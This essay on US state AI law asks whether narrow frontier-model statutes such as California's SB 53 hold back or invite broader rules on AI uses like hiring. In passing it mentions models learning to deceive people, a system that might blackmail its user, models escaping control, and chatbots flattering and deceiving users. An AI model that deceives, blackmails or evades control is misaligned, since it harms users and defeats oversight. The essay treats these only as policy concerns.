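# Do Narrow Frontier-Model Laws Prevent or Invite Broader Regulation of AI Uses?

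## What separates rules on frontier models from rules on uses of AI?

State legislatures write much of the law on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, counts more than 1,200 AI bills introduced in those legislatures in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and almost 150 that became law. News reports tend to call all of these "AI legislation", although a bill on election deepfakes has little in common with a bill on rogue AI systems.

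Frontier-model rules impose legal duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. Use-based rules regulate particular applications of AI, such as screening job applicants or pricing insurance, regardless of which model is used. Colorado has the best-known American example. Frontier rules mostly concern catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, while use-based rules mostly concern unfair or unexplained decisions about individual people.

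Policy writers disagree about how laws on frontier models affect laws on uses of AI. Some expect a narrow frontier law to satisfy the demand for action and so spare businesses broader, clumsier rules. Others expect it to make those rules more likely. Knowing precisely what each kind of law regulates helps in judging between these views.

### Model, company, use and conduct

The policy analyst Dean Ball, who later advised the White House, distinguished between rules on models, rules on uses and rules on conduct in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a May 2024 post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. A year later, he and the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for a fourth approach, rules on companies.

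A rule on models binds the developer of any model that has a certain measurable property, usually the amount of training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25. Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can check it afterwards. But compute is a proxy for what a model can do, and capability is itself a proxy for risk, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, another paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out. A rule based on compute can therefore fail to target the risks it was meant to address.

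Legislators have tried to fix the compute threshold by adding a second test, and the effect depends on whether a model must meet one test or both. An early version of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations or models that performed as well as those. It would therefore have covered later models that reached the same performance with less compute. The final version covered only models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost. This narrowed the bill because, as computing gets cheaper, a model could pass the compute threshold and still fall outside it.

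Entity-based regulation applies to the company developing AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, offered sample wording that would cover any firm spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Such a firm would answer for all its risky activity, including things that are not properties of a model, such as how it guards valuable algorithms, vets staff and uses its own models internally. They favor this approach mainly because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology, and American law already regulates banks and insurers largely in this way. A firm might try to avoid the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labor law have long had tests for common control. They take more seriously the objection that a spending threshold would miss dangerous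 capabilities if these spread to many smaller developers, and they admit they have no very good answer to it.

California's current frontier law, SB 53, combines a compute threshold for models with a revenue threshold for developers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

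A rule on uses applies when someone uses AI for a listed purpose. It mainly binds the deployer (the business or agency that uses the system) and sometimes the vendor.

Rules on conduct are general law, which prohibits acts such as fraud, theft and discrimination whoever commits them and whatever tool they use. Ball uses emotion recognition to show how rules on AI use differ. A manager may lawfully guess an employee's mood from her face, but the EU AI Act prohibits using an AI system to do so at work, except for medical or safety purposes. A conduct rule would treat both cases the same way. The two kinds of rule are easily confused. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025), writing for the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in technology startups, argued that legislators should leave model-building alone, but he mostly recommended enforcing existing fraud, civil rights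 and consumer law. "Regulate the use" can therefore mean either new duties for every employer with a chatbot or almost no new law.

### One rejected applicant

Suppose a company in Denver receives 200 applications for one job. A recruiter pastes the résumés into a general-purpose chatbot, asks for a ranking, and interviews the top ten. The applicant ranked 140th gets a rejection email. Suppose also that the ranking correlated with race, the rejection broke Colorado's anti-discrimination law, and the chatbot runs on a model whose developer SB 53 covers as a large company.

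The developer's duties came first, probably months before the recruiter opened the chat window. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. By the day it releases a model, it must also publish a report that lists the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use, and summarizes its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the state attorney general can sue to collect.

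Developers owe all of these duties to the public or the state, not to the applicant. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and involves a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A biased ranking of applicants does not meet this definition, even if many employers repeat it.

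An entity-based law would leave her in the same position. It would cover the developer because of the developer's spending, even if the chatbot ran on a small model. The developer might have to periodically disclose new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its systems, but it would have no duty to her under the law.

The use-based rule reaches the employer. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions from January 1, 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). For a rejection after that date the employer owes the applicant several things:

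- before it uses the ranking, a clear notice that an automated tool will influence the decision (a prominent public posting will do);
- within 30 days of the rejection, a plain-language account of the decision and of the chatbot's part in it, with a way to ask for more;
- if she asks, a chance to correct wrong personal data, and a review by a trained person with power to overturn the result, so far as that is "commercially reasonable".

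The employer must also keep records for three years. If it ignores these duties, the applicant cannot sue under the act. The attorney general enforces the act and normally has to give the employer 60 days to fix a violation.

The act would not apply if the recruiter had asked the chatbot only to summarize the résumés for her own reading, with no score or ranking. It also exempts general-purpose chatbots, provided that nobody markets, configures or intends them for decisions such as hiring and that their terms of use forbid it. A recruiter who uses a chatbot to rank applicants seems to intend it for such a decision, so the exemption probably doesn't cover this employer. The developer is less likely to have duties under the act, because those duties, mainly to give employers documentation, arise only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool for such decisions.

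General law applies last. The applicant can bring a claim under Colorado's anti-discrimination law whether a chatbot, a spreadsheet or a manager's hunch put her at number 140. SB 26-189 confirms that using an automated tool is no defense. It also has courts divide fault between the employer and the developer, but the developer bears a share only if the employer used the tool as the developer intended or marketed it. Relying on general law alone is difficult in practice because someone who never learns that software ranked her has little reason to suspect anything. The notice in the use-based rule is meant to tell her.

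If the same developer sells its model to Colorado employers as a hiring assistant, both states' laws apply. California requires a framework and incident reports because of the model's size and the developer's revenue. Because the product is used for hiring, Colorado requires the developer to give its customers there a statement of the tool's uses, known limits and categories of training data. Complying with one law does not excuse a breach of the other, since both statutes leave other legal duties in place. A startup's small résumé-scoring program would fall under only the use-based rule, while a frontier model that its developer keeps in-house for research would fall under only the frontier rule.

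### Why start with the model, or with the use

The argument for frontier rules is that models acquire dangerous capabilities in training, before anyone has chosen a use for them. A model might learn to deceive people, for example, or learn enough biology to help a weapon-maker. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that users generally cannot detect such properties and may be harmed by them, so a rule on uses makes little sense against a system that might blackmail its own user. Rules on uses would also require legislators to list the dangerous uses in advance, when even the technology's makers cannot foresee how it will be used. Frontier developers are few, perhaps five to ten American firms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that watching them gives governments an early look at capabilities that many others will soon have.

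The argument for use-based rules is that, as Curl and Rozenshtein observe, very few harms are recognizable without context. A model uses the same ability to write a phishing email as to write ordinary marketing copy. An employer knows how it uses a general-purpose model to sort job applicants, but the developer cannot see which of its customers are doing this, or how. No test that the developer ran before release would have shown what happened to applicant 140, because the harm depended on the particular résumés, the job and a recruiter who read only the top ten.

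These arguments hardly conflict, because they concern different harms. Someone could accept both and want both kinds of law. Disagreement arises when legislators have time for only one, or when one of the laws is badly drafted.

### What "poorly targeted" means

A rule can cover a lot of conduct that does not cause the harm in question (over-coverage) or leave out a lot that does (under-coverage). Both can be judged only against a stated harm. For example, SB 53 is a law about catastrophes, so it is not defective for leaving out biased hiring.

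The standard example of over-coverage is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk-management plans and impact assessments (which record a system's expected risks and the steps taken against them) wherever AI could materially affect a person's access to things such as jobs, loans or insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are critics of such bills, argue that it defined a decision so loosely that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm picks who sees the post. They concede that a court might have rejected that reading.

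Frontier rules can also cover too much or too little. A fixed compute threshold covers more ordinary developers as computing gets cheaper, yet it can miss highly capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Models of this type gain much of their ability from working longer on each question after training, which a training threshold does not count.

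Supporters of use-based laws reject the label "poorly targeted" for their own bills. They argue that a law must be broad to work, because employers turn most applicants away at an early screening stage and a law that covered only the final hiring decision would miss most of the rejections. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* recounts how Colorado's act came out of several years of negotiation between consumer-protection advocates and people worried about cost. The act exempts advertising. A critic of HB 1709 will find that exemption sensible, but an advocate may see a gap, because an algorithm that never shows a job advertisement to older workers shuts them out as surely as one that ranks them badly. Whether a particular law is poorly targeted therefore has to be argued case by case, and part of the disagreement is over which harms count.

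### Five predictions

The table lists the five main positions on how a frontier law affects use-based rules, along with what to expect if each is correct.

| Position | Claim | If a frontier law passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | A narrow frontier law lowers the chance of broader use-based rules. | Fewer broad use-based rules than there would have been | More of them than if it had passed |
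| Vacuum | Blocking a narrow law leaves a demand for action that broader laws then meet. | That demand is at least partly met | Broader bills gain support because the narrow one failed |
| Drift | A frontier law or its regulator expands over time to govern uses. | Amendments or agency rules reach uses, perhaps years later | No expansion by this route |
| Diversion | Frontier rules draw attention and effort away from use-based rules that people need. | Fewer use-based rules, including good ones | Effort returns to uses, unless the fight over the frontier bill goes on |
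| Independence | The two kinds of law answer different pressures and hardly affect each other. | No change | No change |

Shield and diversion both predict fewer rules on uses after a frontier law passes. They differ over whether the missing rules would have been any good, so deciding between them requires examining which bills died and what those bills would have done, not just counting statutes. Shield and drift can both be true if a frontier law leads a legislature to pass fewer rules on uses for a few years and is then expanded.

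Every entry in the table depends on a comparison with what would have happened without a frontier law, which nobody can observe. Suppose a state passes four use-based laws in the two years before its frontier law and six in the two years after. The increase doesn't by itself refute the shield argument, because bills were multiplying everywhere in this period. If the state would otherwise have passed nine, the frontier law prevented three. If it would have passed six anyway, the frontier law had no effect, and if it would have passed three, the frontier law may have invited the other three.

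The usual remedy is to compare the state with similar states that passed no frontier law, or with its own earlier trend. Neither comparison works well here. Legislatures that are keen to regulate AI will tend to pass both kinds of law, which makes frontier laws appear to lead to use-based ones even where they have no effect. There are also very few cases, since only three states have frontier laws. The governor of Illinois signed his state's on July 6, 2026, as PYMNTS reported in *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026), and the legislature has not had a full regular session since.

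## Why might a narrow frontier law hold back broader rules?

There are only three state laws to count, so much of the answer depends on whether a frontier law could plausibly lead to fewer rules on AI uses. In 2024, several writers suggested how it could. They wanted AI to spread through the economy with little paperwork, and they feared that defeating a frontier bill would make this harder.

Samuel Hammond supplied the premise in May 2024, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ninety Five Theses on AI*. He wrote that using compute thresholds to pick out the leading labs for testing and disclosure is "as light-touch and well-targeted as it gets", while rules based on use often end up far broader. Ball objected in Hyperdimensional that people like him wanted neither kind of rule, only existing law on conduct. Hammond replied in a comment that he too would prefer conduct rules to rules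 on uses, but that this had little to do with the case for watching a handful of labs. Their exchange shows that the shield argument assumes legislators who can't pass a frontier law will regulate uses instead. If they would settle for enforcing the law on fraud and discrimination, opponents could block a frontier bill without bringing on broader rules.

The following month, a reader of Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, made the shield argument. Ball had warned in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* that an agency for frontier models would be pressured to police uses too. The reader shared this worry but feared that "we may need minimal regulation now to fend off much worse regulation". Suppose a teacher used AI to help cover up the abuse of students, and an interest group played up the story. An existing agency would make small concessions to look responsive. Without one, politicians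 would write a new law in the middle of the panic, and the reader expected that law to be broader and worse.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, partly because it covered only the largest models and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. Hammond accepted that explanation. He wrote that the bill's opponents would "regret not accepting the narrow approach" and that California's next attempt would be a "SAG-AFTRA bill from hell", referring to the screen actors' union. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, didn't believe the governor's stated reason but expected much the same result. When a pseudonymous commentator predicted that the bill would come back stronger, Mowshowitz replied that it would come back "wrong". He thought Newsom was clearly going to sign some AI bills and would sign others if he rejected this one. Mowshowitz predicted an ever-growing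 list of things that businesses must make sure an AI does or doesn't do, like the EU AI Act. These duties would often be absolute, where SB 1047 had asked for reasonable care, and would fall hardest on the startups and academics that SB 1047 had exempted.

Hammond and Mowshowitz were making the vacuum argument, in which the veto itself adds to the demand for broad rules. A company deciding whether to fight a bill already on the governor's desk can ignore how this differs from the reader's shield argument, since either way it compares a future with the law to one without it. But the difference matters before anyone has introduced a bill, because if a failed frontier bill leaves more demand for regulation than before, opponents of broad rules would have done best with no frontier bill at all.

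### What the bet is worth

Imagine a trade association that opposes broad rules on AI uses and must decide whether to back a frontier law. Let F be what the frontier law would cost its members and U what a broad law would cost them. Let p be the chance of a broad law if there is no frontier law, and q the chance if there is one. Without the frontier law, the association expects to pay pU. With it, the association pays F for certain and expects to pay qU on top. Backing the frontier law therefore pays if

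F < (p − q)U.

The figures below are invented, with F = 1 and U = 20.

| Case | Chance of a broad law | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| No frontier law | 0.30 | 0.30 × 20 = 6.0 |
| Frontier law, large effect | 0.20 | 1 + 0.20 × 20 = 5.0 |
| Frontier law, small effect | 0.28 | 1 + 0.28 × 20 = 6.6 |

The association should back the narrow law if it cuts the chance of a broad one by more than five percentage points, and fight it if the cut is smaller. The decision depends on the size of that cut, p − q, which nobody has measured.

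Hammond and Mowshowitz mostly gave reasons to think that broad rules were coming and would be expensive, not that a frontier law would make them less likely. Ball and Ramakrishnan agreed about the expense in their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, where they called use-based regulation often "much more" onerous than model-based regulation. But if a company is certain that a broad law will pass with or without a frontier law, it shouldn't spend money backing a frontier law to prevent it.

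The sum also assumes that one party pays both F and U. But a few developers pay F, while employers, insurers and hospitals pay most of U, at least at first. An association of retailers that train no models would pay almost none of F, so even a small fall in the chance of a broad law would make a frontier law worth backing. Someone who thinks rejected job applicants need the protection of a broad law would count U as a benefit, so for them a large p − q is a reason not to settle for the frontier law.

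The writers quoted above and the people who answered them suggest four mechanisms that could make p and q differ. Each implies something an observer could check.

### Meeting the demand to "do something"

In *What's up with the States?* (Hyperdimensional, 2025), Ball wrote that most legislators behind that year's thousand-odd AI bills felt an urge "to do something about AI". If passing a frontier law satisfies that urge, the argument goes, legislators will have less reason to pass a law on hiring software next.

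Yet in the same essay Ball doubted that this would work. Because SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act deal with catastrophes rather than the harms people see around them, he was "skeptical that the public will be convinced" that the state had regulated AI. He added that the bills' sponsors would agree and had many more AI laws in mind, which also worried him.

Polling on SB 1047 points in the same direction. The AI Policy Institute, which favored regulation, agreed on neutral wording with Ball, a critic of the bill, and found 62 percent in favor and 25 percent against. Mowshowitz, who reported the result, conceded that most voters hadn't thought about the issue and didn't much care. Voters are unlikely to feel relieved by the passage of a bill they barely noticed. Opinion experiments can test the separate question of whether worry about catastrophe displaces worry about everyday harms at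 all.

A defender of the shield argument could answer Ball with the reader's example of a scandal. The law needn't keep voters content in ordinary times, so long as officials have something to point to when a story breaks. This answer fits SB 1047 better than SB 53, because when the reader wrote, SB 1047 included a Frontier Model Division to run it. The state offices that handle SB 53 could do little under that law about a scandal in a school.

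Another possibility is that legislators matter more than voters. Sessions are short, and a senator who has passed a famous AI law may move on to another issue, such as housing. But not all supporters of frontier laws think those laws are enough. The forum post *What are the theories of change behind SB53 and the RAISE act?* says that neither law will do much on its own and calls "starting small and working your way up" a classic political strategy. If sponsors think this way, a frontier law could even leave q higher than p.

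The policy writer Anton Leicht comes closest to answering Ball's point, though he mostly concedes it. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026) expected Congress to have a brief chance to legislate after the midterm elections, driven by "a sense of having to do something". He advised safety advocates to build frontier policy into popular measures, such as a child-safety law that also tackles chatbots' tendency to flatter and deceive. If they asked for clever frontier policy on top of what the public wanted, he argued, negotiators would drop it once it got in the way. This may be good advice, but a frontier provision in a child-safety law is no longer a substitute for rules on uses.

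If the mechanism works, a legislature should lose interest in regulating AI uses after it passes a frontier law. If it keeps passing rules on uses at the same rate or faster, that would count against the mechanism, unless it would otherwise have passed even more. California provides little support for the mechanism so far. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists AI laws on firing, workplace surveillance, medical care and legal work that Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, a year after he signed SB 53. Earlier that month he had also signed a law on independent safety evaluations of AI models, so the legislature was still regulating models too.

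Unions pushed for the workplace laws. According to Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, they put forward nine AI bills, told Newsom that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president, and got seven of the bills. Johnson quotes a worker who answers patients' calls at the health company Kaiser Permanente, and whose hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy. Requiring OpenAI to publish its plans for catastrophic risk does not help her or give her union a reason to stop lobbying.

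### Cover for a veto

A frontier law might hold back broader rules through its effect on the governor, even if it affects no one else. A governor who has signed one can veto broader bills and still claim to have acted on AI.

The timing in California is consistent with a narrow frontier law holding back broader rules. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In the following weeks he vetoed two of the most demanding use-based bills the legislature had sent him. SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have regulated automated decisions about workers. AB 1064 would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging a child to self-harm.

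His reasons fit much less well. The trade publication HR Dive reports that he objected to SB 7's "unfocused notification requirements", which would have reached even innocuous tools, and said that coming rules from the state's privacy agency would deal with other parts of the bill. He argued that AB 1064 was so broad that it might ban companion chatbots for minors altogether. He said another law gave the necessary protection, but MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* identifies it as SB 243, a milder law on companion chatbots. Lobbying is another explanation. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* describes an aggressive campaign by technology groups.

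The narrow law gave the governor political cover, but it was on the same subject as the broader proposal. A parent who fears what a chatbot may tell her son might accept a different chatbot law as an answer, but she would find it strange to be offered reporting rules for biological weapons.

Laws on AI uses can also give a politician cover to reject a frontier law, a possibility that neither the shield nor the vacuum argument includes. When Newsom vetoed the frontier bill SB 1047 in 2024, his message cited "over a dozen bills regulating specific, known risks posed by AI" that he had signed in the previous 30 days, including bills on deepfakes.

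If the frontier law made it easier for Newsom to veto broader AI bills in 2025, the effect did not last. In his AB 1064 veto message, he promised to develop another child-safety bill the next year (Axios, *California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025). The No Robo Bosses Act returned in 2026 as SB 947, and he signed it. From July 2027, California employers may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone (Maxwell, *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, 2026). If the system was primarily responsible for the decision, a person must review it and corroborate it with other evidence, such as a manager's evaluation, and the worker must get written notice.

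SB 947 is narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed, but objections to the earlier bill are enough to explain the change. The sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, removed the duty to notify workers in advance, which Newsom had objected to, and dropped gig workers, whose inclusion Uber and Lyft had fought. The narrowing therefore doesn't show that SB 53 held back broader rules.

A frontier law may give a governor political cover to veto broader bills even if the veto messages don't mention it, so the messages alone can't refute this mechanism. Better evidence against it would be a governor who signs a frontier law and then approves broad use-based bills as readily as before. Private testimony from the governor's staff that SB 53 made the 2025 vetoes easier would support it, but none has come out.

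### Keeping safety advocates and unions apart

Just after the 2024 veto of SB 1047, Rob Wiblin, a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, asked people worried about existential risk from AI whether, having failed to pass a narrow bill, they should join a "popular front for an Omnibus AI Bill". Such a bill would combine SB 1047 with rules to satisfy unions, actors, campaigners against disinformation and critics of AI's present harms.

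Safety advocates have technical knowledge and friends in the legislature, and unions have members and votes. Together they might pass a far broader law than either would alone, but if the advocates get their own narrow frontier law, they have no need to help anyone else.

In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball wrote that an "unholy alliance" between safety advocates and the unions could work and, given how people felt about AI, might be the easiest course. He still hoped the advocates would refuse it. He saw them as broadly pro-science and wary of heavy state intervention, and thought the world would lose something if they became one more group that was simply against technology. He suggested splitting SB 1047 into separate questions about audits, whistleblowers and transparency and looking for agreement on any one of them. SB 53 later took up whistleblower protection and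 transparency, so it resembles the deal he had in mind.

Mowshowitz agreed with Ball but was more open to bargaining. He wrote that safety advocates could accept stricter rules on deepfakes or copyright than they thought ideal if they got what they needed, but should never back a destructive bill because it was destructive. He also recognized that the choice might not be theirs, since ordinary liberals and conservatives far outnumber people who worry about extinction and could write broad AI bills that don't address it.

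The coalition argument has a historical problem, because the alliance existed before the veto that was supposed to create it. SAG-AFTRA had endorsed SB 1047, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. Encode Justice, one of the bill's co-sponsors, had recruited more than a hundred of the union's members to support it. According to Ball, some of them backed the bill even though they dismissed catastrophic risk.

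The two camps also stayed together on SB 53, which passed. Encode Justice co-sponsored that bill as well, and the California State Assembly's analysis lists labor, AI safety groups and Anthropic as supporters. The Service Employees International Union also supported it, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*.

In both cases, though, unions were helping safety advocates, while the mechanism concerns safety advocates helping unions. The mechanism would be doubtful if safety groups that already had a frontier law went on to sponsor broad use-based bills. There is no clear sign of this in California, where the co-sponsors Johnson names for the 2026 labor bills are all unions or union federations. Perhaps SB 53 did keep the safety groups from joining them. But their absence would lower q only if the unions needed their help, and the unions won seven of their nine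 bills anyway, which suggests that they were strong enough on their own.

### A template to copy

State legislators borrow from one another because a bill already tested in another state takes less work to draft and is easier to defend against charges of recklessness. An enacted frontier law might protect businesses from broader rules in states whose legislatures had no settled plan for AI. A legislator looking for an AI bill could copy California's frontier law instead of Colorado's broader law on AI uses.

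Templates for state AI laws do spread. By early 2025, Ball reports, nearly 20 states, including Texas, had bills modeled on Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination. The bills then failed in nearly all of those states. SB 53 can't have caused this, because they failed before Newsom signed it. Ball attributed much of the failure to Colorado, which was having so much trouble putting its own act into effect that Governor Jared Polis supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Legislators elsewhere could see that Colorado's model was in trouble, whether or not they had a better one.

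States next copied a mixture of laws. Ball identified two trends, frontier transparency and limits on AI in mental health care, and found the mental health laws of Nevada and Illinois much more alarming than SB 53. He argued that the Illinois law could require a chatbot to refuse a lonely user who asks for help with his mood. Illinois later passed a frontier law as well, so a legislature can evidently adopt both kinds, and a short law limited to one use can be as poorly targeted as a long, broad one.

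Copying can also raise developers' costs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that frontier bills could produce a patchwork if states took dramatically different approaches, and the early drafts compared in Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* did diverge. New York's bill at that time covered some models that had cost as little as $5 million to build. Michigan's ignored compute and covered any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. SB 53 prevents California's cities and counties from adding their own frontier rules, but it can't bind other states. If ten states each write their own version, developers pay closer to ten times F, and the chance of broad laws has to fall correspondingly further to make up for it.

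Testing whether a frontier template displaces a broad one requires following individual bills. If a sponsor withdrew a Colorado-style bill and introduced a copy of SB 53, that would be good evidence of displacement. If the same states adopt both kinds of law, or if Colorado-style bills fail just as often where nobody has proposed a frontier law, the frontier template is probably not displacing the broad one.

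## Could a frontier law grow into regulation of uses?

The argument that a frontier law shields against broader regulation works only if the law stays narrow. If officials later extend it to AI uses in schools, clinics and law firms, a trade association that backed it to avoid broad rules ends up with both. Ball predicted that officials would do this in his May 2024 Hyperdimensional essay, *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*. He used SB 1047 as his example but meant the argument to apply to any agency that regulates AI models.

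### A regulator with too little to do

Ball assumed that AI will threaten the livelihoods of politically influential groups, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, over ten to twenty years and perhaps sooner. Ball also assumed that regulators are open to pressure from these groups and from the politicians who answer to them.

He then imagined working at SB 1047's Frontier Model Division, which was meant to guard against catastrophes. If terrorists were using AI to knock out water plants, the FBI would be unlikely to leave the response to a small state office. If nothing like that happened, the staff would have little to do but file the safety certificates that developers sent in, since the bill gave them no power to approve models, but they would still want to prove their worth.

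Meanwhile, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, or move them to private schools that use it to cut costs. Public schools lose pupils and then staff. Teachers' unions, which are among the most powerful political groups in California, want something done. Ball expected large general-purpose models to outperform programs built for a single task, so the AI tutor would probably run on a model that the division already oversaw. Legislators and union officials would therefore ask the division whether the tutor is biased, whether it follows the state curriculum, and what happens if a child asks it how to make a bomb.

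The division has no authority over any of this, but it has expertise and a budget that it could lose. It also holds certificates in which developers gave "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, a standard vague enough that the division could find fault with a certificate on a second look. So the division, or the attorney general, sends a stern letter, demands internal records and perhaps sues. In the next session, legislators reward the division with more staff and wider powers.

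Ball also saw a quicker route to regulating uses, through the bill's rules on fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, for example on legal documents. SB 1047 applied to an original model only if it cost at least $100 million, but it applied to a fine-tuned version of such a model according to the compute used for the fine-tuning, and the division could change that threshold at any time. Ball saw no reason why it couldn't set the threshold low enough to cover almost any model used in education or legal services. This part of the argument concerns a draft, and legislators changed both the agency and its threshold powers before the bill reached Governor Newsom.

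Each step of the story is plausible, but all of them have to happen. If each of four steps has a 70 percent chance (an invented figure), the chance that the division ends up regulating AI in schools is about 24 percent. Ball would answer that schools are only an example, and that doctors, lawyers and others will each make their own attempt. With five such groups, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 75 percent if their attempts are independent. The chance is lower in practice, because all five would be pressing the same office, and if it resists one group it may well resist the others.

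Groups with this much influence can also more simply lobby the legislature directly. Nevada, which has no frontier regulator, banned its schools from using AI to do the work of a counselor, psychologist or social worker. Ball described the ban in 2025 and hinted that interest groups were behind it. If he was right, the pressure he predicted is real, but the groups applied it directly to the legislature. A frontier regulator would matter most to a group in a state where the legislature had refused to act.

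### From the company's plan to the state's plan

By 2025 Ball was assessing a different kind of law. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both still bills, would let the largest developers write their own safety plans but require them to publish and follow those plans. In the second Hyperdimensional essay, *What's up with the States?*, he called this approach "pseudoregulatory", meaning public regulation of private regulation. He liked a good deal about it, because companies could experiment and didn't need government approval for their plans.

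Ball worried that such a law gives later legislatures "an easy hook". Once a state requires a plan, legislators can pass a series of short amendments specifying what goes into it, who checks it and what standard it must meet, and by then the state is regulating developers directly. He thought the bills were already moving in that direction. One passage called for developers to explain whether they could promptly shut down copies of their models, whom they would notify in an emergency and how quickly.

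The 2025 version of the argument requires only a legislature that meets every year, not an idle regulator or angry teachers. It could end with very strict rules for five companies and no new rules for anyone else, whereas the 2024 version ends with an agency regulating AI tutors.

Both bills then got weaker. SB 53 as enacted requires only that a developer's plan describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, without the detail about shutdowns. Ball had also complained that developers would have to report too many cases of models deceiving them, and suggested limiting the duty to deception that poses a material risk. The final law requires reports only of deception that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments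 that brought it close to California's law. But bills are often weakened before they are signed, and the drift argument is about what happens afterwards.

Ball also raised the possibility that SB 53 could expand to new uses without being amended. The leading AI developer of 2030 might build models for robots. SB 53 defines AI models to include systems whose outputs influence "physical or virtual environments", so it would probably cover a general-purpose robot model trained with enough compute. California's law would then apply to robots in factories and homes, a use no legislator had thought about, but only to robots that might cause a catastrophe.

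### What the enacted laws allow

Much of the commentary on these laws describes drafts. Ball's 2025 essay lists yearly outside audits in SB 53, starting after 2030, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly independent audit in New York. Neither final law requires these audits. The table compares the final texts of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315.

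| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Harms | One incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons help, unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes, or loss of control | Same | Same |
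| Main duties | Published safety framework; report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | Same framework and model reports; incident reports within 72 hours; registration every two years; a share of the regulator's costs | Much as in New York, but with yearly registration, whistleblower protection and audits |
| Enforcing body | Attorney general; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and can fine developers that fail to register | Attorney general; the state emergency management agency has the same role as New York's office |
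| Rulemaking power | Only to accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's | General power to implement the act, including new reporting and publication duties | No general power in the sections that set out the duties |
| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Amendment route | From 2027, the Department of Technology advises the legislature each year on three definitions | From 2028, the office's yearly report may recommend any change to the legislature | From 2029, the agency's yearly report may do the same |

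Suppose a teachers' union in California wants the state to act against an AI tutor that ignores the curriculum. The Office of Emergency Services may read the union's complaint, but ignoring the curriculum does not meet the definition of a critical safety incident. SB 53 lets the office write only one kind of regulation, which has nothing to do with schools. The office also handles wildfires and earthquakes, so its staff are unlikely to look for extra work.

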